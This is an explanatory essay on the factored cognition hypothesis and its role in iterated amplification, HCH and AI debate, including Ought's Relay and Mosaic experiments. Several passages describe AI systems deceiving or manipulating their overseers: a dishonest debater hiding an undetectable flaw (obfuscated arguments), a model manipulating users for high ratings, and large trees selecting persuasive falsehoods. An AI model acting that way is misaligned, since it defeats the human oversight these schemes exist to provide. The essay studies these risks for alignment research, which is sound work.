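# The factored cognition hypothesis: can hard reasoning be split into small independent subtasks?

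## What the hypothesis claims and why iterated amplification needs it

The factored cognition hypothesis is that people or machines can carry out complex cognitive tasks by combining small, mostly independent subtasks, where whoever does a subtask sees only that piece of the problem. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Ought, a non-profit research group in San Francisco, stated the hypothesis and set out to test it in 2018. They were motivated by AI alignment, the effort to build AI systems that try to do what their users want. Paul Christiano, a researcher then at OpenAI and a member of Ought's board, had a plan for training such systems called iterated amplification, which depends on being able to split hard reasoning into subtasks of this kind.

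Suppose you have 15 minutes and a computer. You can answer many questions by looking things up, running some calculations and weighing a few considerations, but you don't have time to learn even the vocabulary of an unfamiliar branch of physics. Now suppose that during those 15 minutes you can hand out up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself. Each copy is as able and motivated as you are and also has 15 minutes, but the copies run so fast that you get every answer immediately. Each copy also has 100 copies of its own, and so on. Ought's *Factored Cognition* uses this thought experiment to ask which tasks, if any, would remain out of reach.

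The hypothesis is that hard reasoning can be split into small independent subtasks. This is a bold claim because the workers are context-limited, meaning that each sees only the subtask at hand, for a short time, and not the larger problem. Each subtask therefore has to be self-contained, so that someone can solve it without knowing what it is for. In a progress report of July 2018, Ought described the workers as agents "who don't know the big picture", and distinguished true isolation from the case where a single person writes out the entire breakdown. A single author carries understanding from one branch to the next without noticing, so one person's tidy outline is weak evidence that strangers could have done the same work. At that point, Ought had run only informal trials with a single author.

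The hypothesis can apply to producing an answer (factored generation) or to checking an answer that someone else produced (factored evaluation). Success at one does not guarantee success at the other. Iterated amplification in its basic form needs factored generation, while debate, a training scheme in which two AI systems argue before a weaker judge, relies on factored evaluation.

People have also used the name more loosely. In the Alignment Forum entry *Factored Cognition*, Bloom calls it an approach to artificial intelligence. Stuhlmüller later corrected this sort of usage, including his own early presentation of the idea. He defines factored cognition as the research question of whether, and how, complex cognitive tasks break down into fairly small, meaningful pieces, and says it is not an approach to alignment on its own. A clear yes wouldn't settle how to train a trustworthy system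 with the result. The question would also interest people who only want better tools for delegating mental work to one another.

### What one worker sees and does

Ought's basic unit is the workspace, where one worker handles one question in isolation. The worker can write notes on a scratchpad, ask a subquestion, or reply. Each subquestion opens a new workspace where a different worker has the same options, and the result is a tree of questions under the original one, called the root question. Each workspace has a limited budget, which keeps the tree finite. The worker decides how to divide that budget among subquestions and can allow a bigger subtree under the one they think matters most.

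Only questions and answers pass between workspaces. A different person works in each one, for at most about 15 minutes, so nobody can build up a private understanding of the problem over hours or days. These limits are deliberate, so that whatever the system works out is written down somewhere and a machine can in principle learn from it.

If workers could exchange only short plain-text messages, they couldn't include a whole novel in a question about its plot or send back a book-length answer. Ought therefore lets them use pointers, short references to large objects that workers can pass on without reading the objects. A worker might receive "Why does the hero of #1 leave home?", where #1 stands for the novel, and ask someone else "Which chapters of #1 mention the hero's home?" Much of the work then resembles programming. A worker may hold an instruction and a long list, split off the first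 item, and send the item and the remainder to two other people without knowing what the instruction is for.

Stuhlmüller treated the human in this system as a stateless map from contexts to actions. A context is a snapshot of a workspace, containing the question, the notes and the answers so far. Given a snapshot, the person picks an action, such as asking a subquestion. "Stateless" means that the choice depends only on that snapshot, not on anything the person remembers from earlier ones. A transition function then takes the snapshot and the action and produces the next snapshots. If the action is a subquestion, it produces two snapshots, one of the parent workspace with a place reserved for the answer and one of a new workspace containing only the subquestion. The tree grows as the person's choice and the transition function alternate.

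Multiplying 37 by 24 takes four steps:

| Worker | What the worker sees | What the worker does |
|---|---|---|
| A | "What is 37 × 24?" | Notes that 24 = 20 + 4; asks "What is 37 × 20?" and "What is 37 × 4?" |
| B | "What is 37 × 20?" | Replies 740 |
| C | "What is 37 × 4?" | Replies 148 |
| D | "What is 37 × 24?", A's note, and the answers 740 and 148 | Adds 740 + 148 and replies 888 |

B cannot tell whether 37 × 20 belongs to a tax return or a bridge design, and does not need to. It makes no difference whether D is A again or a stranger, because the map is stateless. The same split works for numbers too long to fit in any message, with pointers to blocks of digits in place of the digits. But the example is easy because everyone learned this way of splitting a product at school, so nobody in the tree had to find it.

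### A weaker and a stronger claim

Stuhlmüller separated two easily confused questions. The weaker one is whether, for essentially all important tasks, factored cognition can match what one person achieves by working for a long time. Someone who spends six months on a problem forms hunches, drops bad ideas, and may think of the answer while doing something else. The question is whether many people who each work for only 15 minutes can reach the same result.

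The stronger question is whether the scheme keeps improving as the tree grows until, with a large enough budget, it beats any other systematic way of solving problems and reaches essentially any level of ability. If so, the answer to the weaker question is also yes. But the stronger claim could fail even if the weaker one holds, because trees might match a diligent expert and then stop improving however many workers joined. The stronger claim assumes that anyone above a certain level of general ability could eventually solve whatever an arbitrarily intelligent system could solve, given unlimited time and memory and assistants of the same ability, and that at least some human experts are above that level.

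### Why proponents expected decomposition to reach far

The most down-to-earth argument is an analogy with organisations. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) observes that teams often far outperform individuals, and that copies of an AI system should be easier to coordinate than people because they have no career ambitions or conflicting preferences. The copies can work one after another, so the task doesn't have to be suited to parallel work. The collaboration can also be inefficient, since ten copies that together do 10% better than one already provide enough improvement to train on.

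Their example is a choice between two designs for a city's transit system. One copy might compare how useful the designs are, another might compare their costs, and a third might search for risks. The cost question divides again into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city, and construction divides into finding comparable projects and working out how this one differs from them. A person then weighs the answers, which involves value judgements as well as facts. The outline is believable, but planning departments already divide such problems this way, so it is weaker evidence about problems where nobody knows what the parts are.

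Stuhlmüller made a more general argument that workspaces with pointers can run any algorithm. A programming language's interpreter, the program that reads other programs and carries them out, works by small local rules, such as looking up a variable, evaluating an expression, or applying a function to a result. Each rule fits into a 15-minute workspace, so a tree of workers can act as the interpreter and run any program. If the tree fails at a problem, it must be because the short tasks together did not come up with the right program, since the tree could have run it.

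This is correct, and it answers the objection that workers who see so little could only do simple things, but it doesn't address most of the hypothesis. A room of clerks moving symbols according to a fixed rule book is also universal in this sense, but that is no reason to expect them to discover a cure for a disease. Universality guarantees that the tree can execute a good method once someone has supplied it, but not that people with 15 minutes each will find the method or that the number of steps will stay within any given limit.

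Proponents answered the question of who finds the method by letting workers use some of their budget to decide how to decompose a problem. Stuhlmüller considered this in some ways the most important part of the scheme. Given problem #1, a worker first asks "What approach should we take to #1?" and gets back a pointer, #2, to a plan that may be far too long to read. The worker then asks "What is the result of applying #2 to #1?" The person at the top needs no insight into the problem. As the budget for the planning question grows, the plan can change completely, and a worker can go up another level and ask how best to search for plans.

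Such meta-reasoning makes the proponents' case much stronger, because the hypothesis then does not depend on the first decomposition a person thinks of. In a very large tree, some branches could try many candidate decompositions, provided that other workers could recognise a good one. But the workers who look for decompositions have as little time and context as everyone else, so meta-reasoning shifts the difficulty to finding a good decomposition under the same limits. Whether that is easier than the original problem is an empirical question.

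Stuhlmüller acknowledged that the usual examples make decomposition look easier than it is. A worker who reads English can directly judge whether one English sentence contradicts another. But a system meant to surpass its workers must also handle languages that none of them reads. The tree then has to build the meaning of a sentence from the meanings of its phrases, and specifying how to do that is far harder than judging a contradiction in a language one reads. For tasks far beyond human ability, the people in the tree would in effect be writing general procedures for learning and for reasoning with concepts.

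### Amplification, distillation and HCH

A full tree takes far more work than any answer is worth. If every worker has 100 assistants and the tree goes three levels below the root, it has 1 + 100 + 10,000 + 1,000,000 = 1,010,101 workspaces. At 15 minutes each, one question would take about 252,500 hours, or some 126 years of full-time work. A fourth level would multiply that by roughly 100. Having a program handle nine tenths of the workspaces would not make the scheme practical, since the remaining tenth of a four-level tree is still ten times the size of the whole three-level one.

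Christiano's plan avoids that much computation by never running the full tree. It alternates two steps. Amplification makes an agent more capable by letting it delegate subquestions to copies of itself or to other assistants. Distillation trains one fast model to give the answers that the slow amplified system would give. In the notation of Christiano and colleagues, H is the human, X is the current model, and Amplify^H(X) is the human working with several copies of X. Given a question Q, H asks X a series of subquestions, reads the replies and composes an answer A. The pair (Q, A) becomes a training example for X, which gradually learns to give directly the answers that H and the copies reached together. H then works with the improved X to produce better answers for X to train on.

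AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that learned Go without human games, was trained in a similar way. A slow search through possible moves improved on a neural network's quick judgement, and the network then learned to predict what the search would choose. The rules of Go determine who wins, but iterated amplification has no such external score, and its only standard for a good answer is how people choose subquestions and combine the replies.

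With idealised, perfect copying, the arithmetic of the tree turns in the plan's favour. Let the first model imitate one person with 15 minutes, so that it stands for 1 workspace. A person with 100 copies of that model does the work of 101 workspaces, and a second model learns to imitate the combination. A person with 100 copies of the second model stands for 1 + 100 × 101 = 10,101, and the round after that reaches 1,010,101. In general, if N(n) is the number of workspaces that the model stands for after n rounds of amplification,

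N(n) = 1 + 100 × N(n − 1), with N(0) = 1.

The imitated tree grows exponentially, but each training example still takes 15 minutes of one person's time and 100 quick calls to a model. Christiano and colleagues reduced the person's work further by training a second model to predict which subquestions the person would ask.

Real copying is imperfect, and Stuhlmüller expected that rich subjects would need much better machine learning than existed in May 2018 and that some would resist distillation altogether. Christiano and colleagues showed that the loop can work on a small scale, using five algorithmic puzzles. These included finding the distance between two points in a network of 64 and tracing where an item ends up after up to 63 rounds of the same shuffle. Tracing an item through 2k rounds can be split into finding where it is after k rounds, then finding where another k rounds take it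 from there. The model learned nearly as quickly as one trained directly on correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to decompose, depending on the puzzle, while ordinary training took tens of millions of examples. But a hand-written program played the part of the human, so, as Christiano and colleagues pointed out, the experiments tested whether training stays stable, not whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks.

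If the rounds never stopped and every copy were perfect, the process would approach an ideal that Christiano had described in 2016 and called HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, a person answers questions with the help of a machine that answers exactly as that person would with access to the same machine. The person therefore consults a copy, who consults another copy, without end. Nobody can build HCH, but it interested Christiano because it precisely defines a person's considered judgement as the answer they would reach with practically unlimited help from versions of themselves.

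HCH also shows why the plan needs the hypothesis. However many rounds of training an amplified system has had, it can be unwound into short human contributions and the messages between them. If no arrangement of such contributions can accomplish a task, further rounds do not help, because the target that the model imitates cannot do the task either. Developers who train directly on results do not have this limit. They can reward a model for whatever works, including strategies that no tree of 15-minute workers would have produced. Christiano wanted a safe method that is competitive, meaning about as capable and as cheap as the unsafe alternatives, because otherwise commercial and political pressure would push people towards those alternatives. If the stronger form of the hypothesis is false, iterated amplification stops being competitive at some level of ability. If even the weaker form is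 false, it falls behind much earlier, to systems that merely match one patient expert. It could still yield useful assistants for the subjects that do decompose, but that is much less than Christiano wanted.

### Why reasoning in small steps might be safer

Splitting up tasks is worth the trouble only if training on results is unsafe. Christiano and colleagues worried that it is, because for hard tasks the results that people can measure are only stand-ins for what they want. For instance, a model that learns to maximise users' reported satisfaction may manipulate users into giving high ratings. Ought's *Factored Cognition* chapter in a later programming tutorial describes a spectrum of approaches, from supervising only final results to building systems from task decompositions that people understand and supervising the individual steps of reasoning. The second kind of system requires factored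 cognition.

The hope was that a system of this second kind could go badly wrong only through a series of steps that people had endorsed one by one. Stuhlmüller thought this was far short of a guarantee but a much better starting point than a process nobody had examined. Such a system would also inherit human uncertainty about ethics and about how to reason, so its designers would not have to settle those subjects in advance. Owain Evans of Oxford gave another reason in the abstract for the Future of Life Institute's *Factored Cognition* grant, which was that under existing methods, an agent can stop acting in line with human interests once its mental resources exceed its overseer's. Amplification is supposed to prevent this by strengthening the overseer along with the agent, since the person who judges the next model has copies of the current one to help.

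Two features meant to make the plan powerful also weaken its safety argument. Under the universality argument, decomposition succeeds even if workers carry out a program rule by rule without understanding its purpose. Each worker can endorse a step such as "apply this function to the next item" without anyone having endorsed what the program does. Distillation raises a more direct problem, because the trained model copies the tree's answers without keeping the tree itself. Christiano and colleagues expected the model to solve problems in its own way, often treating them as a whole, and they saw this as an advantage because solving the pieces separately can be very inefficient. People have then endorsed the steps that produced the training data, but not what the finished model does internally. Stuhlmüller accepted that developers would need other tools to check this, such as adversarial training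 (deliberately searching for inputs that make the model misbehave) and methods for inspecting how a neural network works.

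## The main objections and the replies to them

### Learning that takes months

In his 2018 talk about Ought's work, Stuhlmüller raised one of the hardest cases for his own hypothesis, a problem posed halfway through a mathematics textbook. A student who gets that far has solved many easier problems and learned concepts and rules of thumb that make the new one solvable. The workers in a tree haven't had that preparation and can't acquire it in 15 minutes.

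He was not sure how to solve this, but he tentatively suggested replacing the student's intuition with written structures. Some workers would translate the relevant passages into detailed representations of their meaning, stored behind pointers, and others could then ask whether one proposition implies another. He admitted that this resembled "good old-fashioned AI", the earlier attempt to build intelligence out of explicit symbols and rules. He thought factored cognition could succeed where that attempt had failed because distillation would let it handle exponentially large computations. This helps with the computation needed to use the representations, but less with inventing good ones, which the student spends months doing.

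Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute pressed the same difficulty in a 2018 critique, to which Christiano added point-by-point replies. Yudkowsky imagined workers who each start out knowing only arithmetic, can understand algebra by the end of one day, and then stop. He asked how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that exploits the curvature of the error without computing all of it. He chose this example because it has no everyday metaphor. People can picture a second derivative as acceleration, but he doubted that any picture would let someone without calculus use Hessian-free optimisation in a design, let alone invent it. He was more hopeful about a civilisation of long-lived copies of Christiano. But the plan needs more training examples than could be collected if each person worked for a month.

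Yudkowsky saw one way the tree could succeed. The workers could carry out, symbol by symbol, a program far more intelligent than they were. He called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after John Searle's thought experiment about a man who follows rules for manipulating Chinese characters to produce sensible replies in a language he does not understand. Just as the man cannot use the room to order the food he likes, kind and honest workers could not steer a program whose purpose none of them understood.

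Christiano agreed that well-meaning workers can carry out a harmful program. He argued that particular optimisation pressures make systems harmful, so his plan was to start with weak agents free of those pressures and combine them in ways that add ability but not the pressures. He also agreed that amplification cannot do better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He thought this was good enough, because even people with little time each would eventually converge on adequate answers. He attributed the disagreement to different views on how far cognitive work can be decomposed, and proposed finding simple tasks on which they expected different results and running the experiment. Neither man offered a worked decomposition of a case like the textbook problem.

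Alex Zhu illustrated the objection with a historical example in *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (2019). Christiano hoped that HCH could acquire any knowledge contained in a comparably large computation. Zhu asked why that should hold for a theorem-proving program that reasoned like Srinivasa Ramanujan, the Indian mathematician whose results seemed to come to him suddenly. In one story, Ramanujan was given a puzzle about a street with houses numbered 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The task is to find n and a house x such that the house numbers to the left of x have the same sum as those to its right. Ramanujan answered at once with a continued fraction (fractions nested inside fractions) that solved the problem for all such streets, whatever their length.

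The steps are short once someone has found them. Equal sums mean that x² = n(n + 1)/2, and rearranging gives

(2n + 1)² − 2(2x)² = 1.

This is a case of Pell's equation, X² − 2Y² = 1. The continued fraction for √2 generates a series of fractions, and every second one gives a solution: 3/2, 17/12, 99/70, 577/408. From the last, 2n + 1 = 577 and 2x = 408, so the street has 288 houses and x is 204. A stranger could check any of these steps in a few minutes, but the hard part is thinking of Pell's equation.

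One commenter on *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* found Ramanujan's flash of insight less mysterious than it sounds, because an experienced mathematician might see the reduction to Pell's equation within a minute, and continued fractions were a major theme of Ramanujan's work. If so, HCH would not need to reproduce any special faculty. But the insight then depends on hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, which context-limited workers lack. Zhu himself thought explicit reasoning was enough to verify Ramanujan's results, since later mathematicians have proved nearly all of them, and doubted only that it could reproduce the intuitions behind them. On that view, the example counts against factored generation much more than against factored evaluation.

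Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, also questioned how much computation HCH would need. Christiano had assumed that it would need only a fixed multiple of the other computation's resources. Dai suspected that HCH would have to reverse engineer the theorem prover and develop a theory of why its methods work, and that the computation required could grow much faster than the size of the program. Christiano replied that HCH can rely on an intuition simply because it has a good record, and that the harder obligation arises only when the process behind the intuition is doing something more that the record does not reveal. This makes the requirement easier to meet, but it presupposes that someone already has the intuition, and a tree that must solve the textbook problem unaided has to develop one.

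### The cost of sharing context

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who had worked at several start-ups, argued in 2022 that ordinary business life already shows how hard it is to split up such work. When a business owner and a lawyer write a contract together, the owner knows little law and the lawyer doesn't know what the owner wants. Wentworth expected an owner who was also an expert in contract law to write a much better contract than the pair would. He had seen the same problem between product designers and programmers, and between mortgage salesmen and their customers. Firms have long had strong reasons to solve it, but he saw no good general solution.

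The workers in a tree would be copies with the same background, so they would start with more in common than an owner and a lawyer. But what they know would soon differ. A worker who has spent 15 minutes on one part of a problem knows things about it that the others don't, and can pass them on in only one reply, whereas the owner and the lawyer can keep talking.

One reader objected that large companies accomplish things that individuals cannot, and that nearly all the start-ups funded by Y Combinator that sold or listed for over $100 million had more than 100 employees. Wentworth answered that 100 people can match one person's month of work by letting one of them do it. The hypothesis, however, requires that nobody does a large share. He accepted that some problems divide well, such as those on an assembly line, but argued that a plan for aligning AI has to solve a great many subproblems,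 and that the plan would fail if it included even one that people cannot split without missing something crucial.

An engineer who replied to Wentworth said that ten people can design a better device than any one of them, but that in his experience they do it by constantly explaining things to each other until their understandings of the whole overlap heavily. He had ended up working on a project's algorithms, laser specifications, programmable chips and user requirements, though he was not the best person for any of these jobs. The best fix for a laser problem was sometimes a different algorithm, and a chip problem sometimes disappeared once someone realised that the users needed something slightly different. He expected the same project to collapse if 100 people each spent a tenth of the time on it.

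In his example, "Find a laser that meets this specification" looks like a self-contained subtask, but the right response may be to change the specification. A tree can allow for this by letting a worker report that the question is wrong, so that the worker above can divide the problem differently. But someone still has to notice that an algorithm would solve the laser problem, which takes a fair amount of knowledge about both. Pointers let a worker pass on a thousand pages about the algorithm, but no worker has the time to understand them.

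Dai thought Wentworth was relying too heavily on the analogy with human institutions. Real employees have different interests, even when most of them consciously mean to help, and they are expensive, so firms have to economise on coordination. HCH's workers would share one set of goals, and in the ideal case there would be an endless supply of free labour, including coordinators. Dai pointed out that economists' theories of why firms and market inefficiencies exist depend on people wanting different things, so most of the inefficiency in those models would disappear if everyone wanted the same thing.

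Wentworth replied that much of the difficulty comes from a lack of information. People can learn from a price what something costs elsewhere in the system, which is useful even when they all share a goal. Another participant described a shared house early in the pandemic, where the residents trusted each other's honesty but spent hours each week negotiating rules about takeaway food and walks with friends. They then agreed that each person would pay the house $1 for every one-in-a-million chance of infection they took on, and most of the negotiation stopped. Wentworth added that start-ups of about 20 people had many coordination problems despite having little internal politics. He also argued that firms would spend far more on coordinators if adding more kept helping, though he conceded that good coordinators are expensive and that managers may avoid hiring rivals.

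Dai agreed that gathering information takes a lot of work, but not that this would defeat a system with unlimited free labour. He was sceptical of HCH himself, but thought Wentworth had not explained why shared goals and free labour together would fail to overcome the problems of real organisations. The house example does not settle this, because the residents had limited time and ideal HCH does not. In a real system, though, labour is plentiful only to the extent that distillation works.

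Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, gave three reasons to expect AI systems to do better than bureaucracies, and Wentworth found them unequally convincing:

| Shah's reason | Wentworth's answer |
|---|---|
| People in bureaucracies are often not aligned with the organisation's goals, while the AI workers would be trying to do the task | Most of these plans build the workers by imitating people, so they would behave like people |
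| Every worker is the same model, so designers can develop an elaborate protocol once, while a human organisation has to train each employee in it | He accepted this, but thought it should then be central to the proposals and that people should test it now |
| If each worker asks two subquestions, 100 rounds of amplification approximate 2¹⁰⁰ workers, who could use strategies closed to any human organisation | Bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and nobody had given a reason to expect the trend to reverse |

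Shah replied to the objection about imitating people that he had in mind a system trained to do tasks at about human level, without other human desires. He granted that obtaining such a system might be the hard part, and that size is a reason for optimism only if each larger group at least slightly outperforms the smaller one. He felt good about small teams beating individuals, and about a team of copies of himself who had time to get used to a protocol and improve it. Wentworth agreed that a small team of copies of himself would do far better than one. He imagined that a larger number would form something more like a society, with small teams working in parallel, open forums, and prizes for solving problems.

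By then the two men were fairly close on whether copies can cooperate. But in the arrangements they found most believable, the copies have time to become familiar with shared methods, and in Wentworth's they also have long conversations. Isolated workspaces rule out most of that. The protocol argument is the best reply to the engineer, since a good protocol could specify what each worker must report about neighbouring parts of the problem, although someone would have to write it before knowing which parts will matter.

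### Errors that persuade

Wentworth had another reason for distrusting large trees, which applies even if every worker is trying to help. Suppose a worker deep in the tree ignores the assigned question and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, followed by a compelling but false argument. The worker above finds it important and passes it on. A very large tree will produce many such messages, and passing them upward will select the ones people find hardest to resist repeating.

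How careful the workers must be depends on how many replies each one reads. In a simple model, each worker reads the replies to b subquestions, and a worker who reads a contagious falsehood passes it on with probability q. While such falsehoods are rare, the share of replies that contain one is multiplied by about b × q at each level. With 100 subquestions per worker, the falsehoods spread whenever q is above 1%, so workers must stop more than 99 in every 100. If one reply in 10,000 introduces a contagious falsehood and workers pass on a tenth of those they see, about one answer in ten is contaminated three levels up. If they pass on only one in 200, the share stays near one in 5,000 however tall the tree is. With two subquestions per worker, as in Shah's example, stopping more than half is enough. Real falsehoods would differ in how well they spread, and the workers' average caution matters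 less than their response to the most contagious ones.

Yudkowsky had raised a more deliberate version of the danger. If a large tree ended up running a search for whatever its members would most approve of, he expected the search to find ways of manipulating them, because people who live for one day are "not secure systems". Christiano agreed that this would leave the plan with the problem it was meant to solve, and said amplification works only if it can add ability without that kind of search.

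Ought had considered keeping messages short as a partial defence. Stuhlmüller said that short messages would reduce one class of security vulnerabilities and make the work easier to automate. A one-sentence reply leaves little room for elaborate persuasion. But the engineer's team succeeded by explaining things to each other at length, so limiting message length makes the previous problem worse. Stuhlmüller expected the right limit to be somewhat longer than the messages in his examples, and left the choice to experiments with people.

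Other defences rely on the workers. One participant suggested devoting 90% or even 99% of the tree to watching for bad reasoning, designing incentives and training workers to think well, a larger share than any human organisation could spare. Wentworth replied that those jobs seemed about as hard as aligning AI. Another participant proposed letting workers run laboratory experiments to test ideas that might only sound good. Wentworth said this would make him much more optimistic. He also thought that copies of himself would probably resist contagious falsehoods because they would be watching for them, but he was not confident. He distrusted this kind of reasoning, since most people believe that an organisation made up of their own copies would avoid the usual failures, and most of them are probably wrong.

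Shah accepted that this kind of selection could be a major problem, but he did not think experience with real organisations showed that it was bad enough, on its own, to make teams of agents not worth having. Human institutions are poor evidence either way, because none has been nearly as large as the trees that worry Wentworth, and most can check their beliefs against the world.

### Whether checking can be split

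The objections so far concern a tree that has to produce an answer. Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, requires less from decomposition. One AI system gives an answer, a few subclaims that support it, and the claim that those subclaims imply the answer. Its opponent picks whichever of these statements it rates weakest. The first system defends that statement with further subclaims, and the process repeats until the disputed point is small enough for a human judge to check. If every claim rests on 100 others and the argument is three levels deep, the judge checks only one of the million statements at the bottom.

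Harth (2020), in *Preface to the Sequence on Factored Cognition*, introduced an attempt to study the subject mathematically, as a complement to Ought's experiments. In the formal version, an explanation of a statement s is a list of statements s₁, s₂, … sₙ together with

(s₁ and s₂ and … and sₙ) implies s.

Replacing statements with their explanations, level by level, produces a debate tree. In the version that idealised debate needs, the hypothesis is that every question has at least one debate tree for its correct answer in which the judge can verify every statement at the bottom. To verify a statement, the judge must be very confident that it is true, and being 80% sure is not enough. If the hypothesis holds and both sides play perfectly, giving the correct answer is a stable strategy, because the opponent can find nothing to attack.

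For HCH to work, the tree for the right answer must exist, and workers with little time must also find it. Harth leaned towards thinking that HCH would not become superintelligent, because people improve their decompositions and concepts as they learn, and HCH has trouble doing either, which is the textbook problem again. He was cautiously optimistic about debate, where two powerful systems do the searching. Shah was less willing to rule HCH out. Harth had set aside the possibility that workers could simply try every decomposition, but Shah thought that something close to brute force becomes more plausible in a tree of 10³⁰ workers. With perfect distillation, 99 rounds of doubling would be enough to imitate a tree that size, and he expected imperfect distillation to multiply the effort by perhaps 100. As with meta-reasoning, this works only if workers can recognise a good decomposition.

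Assuming perfect play also creates a difficulty. Beth Barnes and Christiano ran debates with human debaters and judges, and reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard for anyone to find. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem, had no fix for it, and thought it might limit both debate and iterated amplification.

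This can happen, for example, in a debate about whether a 600-digit number is prime. Suppose the number is the product of two large primes. A quick test can show that it is not prime without revealing any of its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime, and argues that it has no factor in any of 100 ranges that together cover everything from 2 up to its square root. Exactly one of those 100 subclaims is false. The honest debater knows this, but neither debater can tell which one. Whichever range the honest debater challenges, the dishonest debater divides it into 100 smaller ranges. It takes about 147 rounds to reach ranges of a million numbers, which a computer could check for the judge. An honest debater who guesses every time has one chance in 10²⁹⁴ of ending at the false subclaim, so the judge almost always checks a true one and sides with the dishonest debater.

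In this case, the judge could run the quick test and reject the argument. For most hard questions no such test exists, and the judge hears one debater insist that the argument must be wrong somewhere. If the judge always believed that complaint, honest debaters would lose too, because their long arguments look the same to the judge. Harth's condition doesn't prevent this, because it requires only that the correct answer have a checkable tree, not that an honest opponent be able to find the flaw in a tree for a wrong answer.

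Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a remedy in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One system, the prover, divides a claim into subclaims, and another, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability without having to name the false one. The prover can then object that an estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. If the estimator gives each of 100 independent subclaims a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only about 37%, which is already reason to doubt the conclusion. To win, the prover has to show that particular estimates are wrong, which is hard if it doesn't know where the flaw is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest debater can win this way with about as much computation as its opponent uses.

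The proof assumes that the argument is stable, meaning that its conclusion does not change when the probabilities of its subclaims shift slightly. An argument that rests on several independent lines of evidence may well be stable. The range-by-range argument about the 600-digit number is not, because a tiny doubt about each range adds up to complete doubt about the whole. This would be true even if the number were prime. An honest prover whose argument is a long chain of reasoning in which every step matters would have to find a stable argument for the same conclusion. Nobody has shown how many important truths have such an argument.

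In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* (2020), Abram Demski questioned whether debate needs the hypothesis. He explored a weaker requirement, roughly that every bad argument has a counterargument the judge will accept, while good arguments survive such attacks. The correct answer would then not need a complete tree that ends in statements the judge can verify. This is closer to how people argue in practice, and it might cover conclusions that nobody can break into small checkable pieces. But obfuscated arguments threaten it just as much, because they are bad arguments to which the honest side has no specific counterargument.

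## What happened when Ought tried it with people

### Programming in ten-minute turns

Many of these objections are predictions about what people can do with a few minutes each. Ought began its own tests in September 2018 with Relay, a game that Buck Shlegeris devised and Ben Goldhaber ran. Programmers worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website whose problems need both a mathematical idea and a working program. Each player had ten minutes with a shared document and code editor, then handed over to someone who had not seen the work. A chain of players ended when one of them found the right answer, which the website could confirm.

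Relay was less restrictive than a tree of workspaces because nobody had to split anything into subquestions, and every player could see the original problem and all the notes. But each player had only ten minutes, while one of them working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for a problem. In a chain, reading what the others had left could take the full ten minutes.

By the end of November, 103 volunteers had started 40 problems, spent 48 hours on them and solved four. Only 25 of the chains had more than five people. Ought's slightly different count at the time was 281 turns in about 47 hours, which averaged seven turns or 70 minutes per problem. One person might also have needed 70 minutes, so many of the failures show only that a relay is not faster than working alone. The longest chain is stronger evidence, because 41 players spent almost seven hours on one problem without solving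 it.

Their task was to count the numbers below 10⁴⁰ that contain every digit from 0 to 9 and in which neighbouring digits always differ by one. The players' program recorded which digits a number had used so far, but one line marked the first digit as unused. The 9 in 9876543210 appears only at the start, so a program with this error wrongly rejects that number. The bug was still there when the last player stopped. A player had to understand both the problem and the program to find it, and ten minutes was too short for that.

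Players got furthest when someone had left them a clear next step that made sense by itself. One player remembered a problem about prime numbers where the next step was to write a fast test of whether a number is prime. A programmer can finish a subtask like that in ten minutes. On other problems, the same player opened ten pages of notes with no obvious next step. Ought also found that it helped when players tidied the notes before leaving, wrote tests for finished parts, and listed which tasks were ready to start. Players needed several turns to learn to work this way instead of pushing on with the problem themselves.

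Ought concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient on such problems than one person. It had not run a proper comparison, and some of the volunteers might have failed at these problems alone. The volunteers were also spread thinly over the 40 problems, and strangers could not be sure of each other's code. Goldhaber later said he had learned little about factored cognition from the game, because he couldn't tell whether to blame the problems, the teams or the software.

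Wentworth drew a much stronger conclusion. A participant had told him that the notes were mostly useless and that people spent their turns catching up or repeating work until one person, usually the same one, ignored the document and solved the whole problem in a single turn. Wentworth took this as proof that people had completely failed to split the problems, which he thought anyone who had worked in a company would expect. He also thought the participant's story basically matched Ought's own account.

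It does match on the messy notes and the wasted turns. But Ought also published a chain in which three attempts quickly built on one another and reached the right answer. The detail about the lone solver matters most because, if it is right, some of the four successes don't count as successes for decomposition. One second-hand report can't establish how often that happened.

Before anyone played, Shah expected poor results. He considered a harder Project Euler problem about rearranging the digits of cube numbers, which Shlegeris was 75% confident of solving alone in five hours. Shah predicted that a relay would be more than 50 times slower, taking over 250 hours, or 1,500 players at ten minutes each. He doubted that they would finish unless one of them could solve the problem alone in ten minutes. He was more hopeful about 45-minute problems, but could imagine the fifth player ignoring the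 first four and working out the answer alone. Shah was still optimistic about large teams of AI systems, while Wentworth was not. Relay's results do little to settle their disagreement, because Shah had expected the game to go badly and was hopeful anyway.

### From producing answers to judging them

In late 2018 Ought also tried real trees, using a web application called Mosaic that showed each person one workspace and hid the rest. Groups of 7 to 10 people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations met online for seven one-hour sessions. They mostly answered reading comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam, and usually had 90 seconds per workspace. A question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours this way, so the groups finished only a few. Ought was confident the groups could learn to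 solve such questions reliably with more time and practice, and called factored cognition "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It also suspected that the 90-second limit had made people frantic, and came to prefer limiting how much text each workspace could receive and send.

In March 2019 Ought switched from splitting up the work of producing answers to splitting up the work of checking them, an approach called factored evaluation. Ought had found that any interesting task needed an extremely large tree of subquestions. It had tried to save effort by letting "oracles", participants who knew the full background, answer the less informative subquestions directly. If an adversary then picked which of the remaining parts to expand, looking for a place where decomposition failed, the setup was close to factored evaluation.

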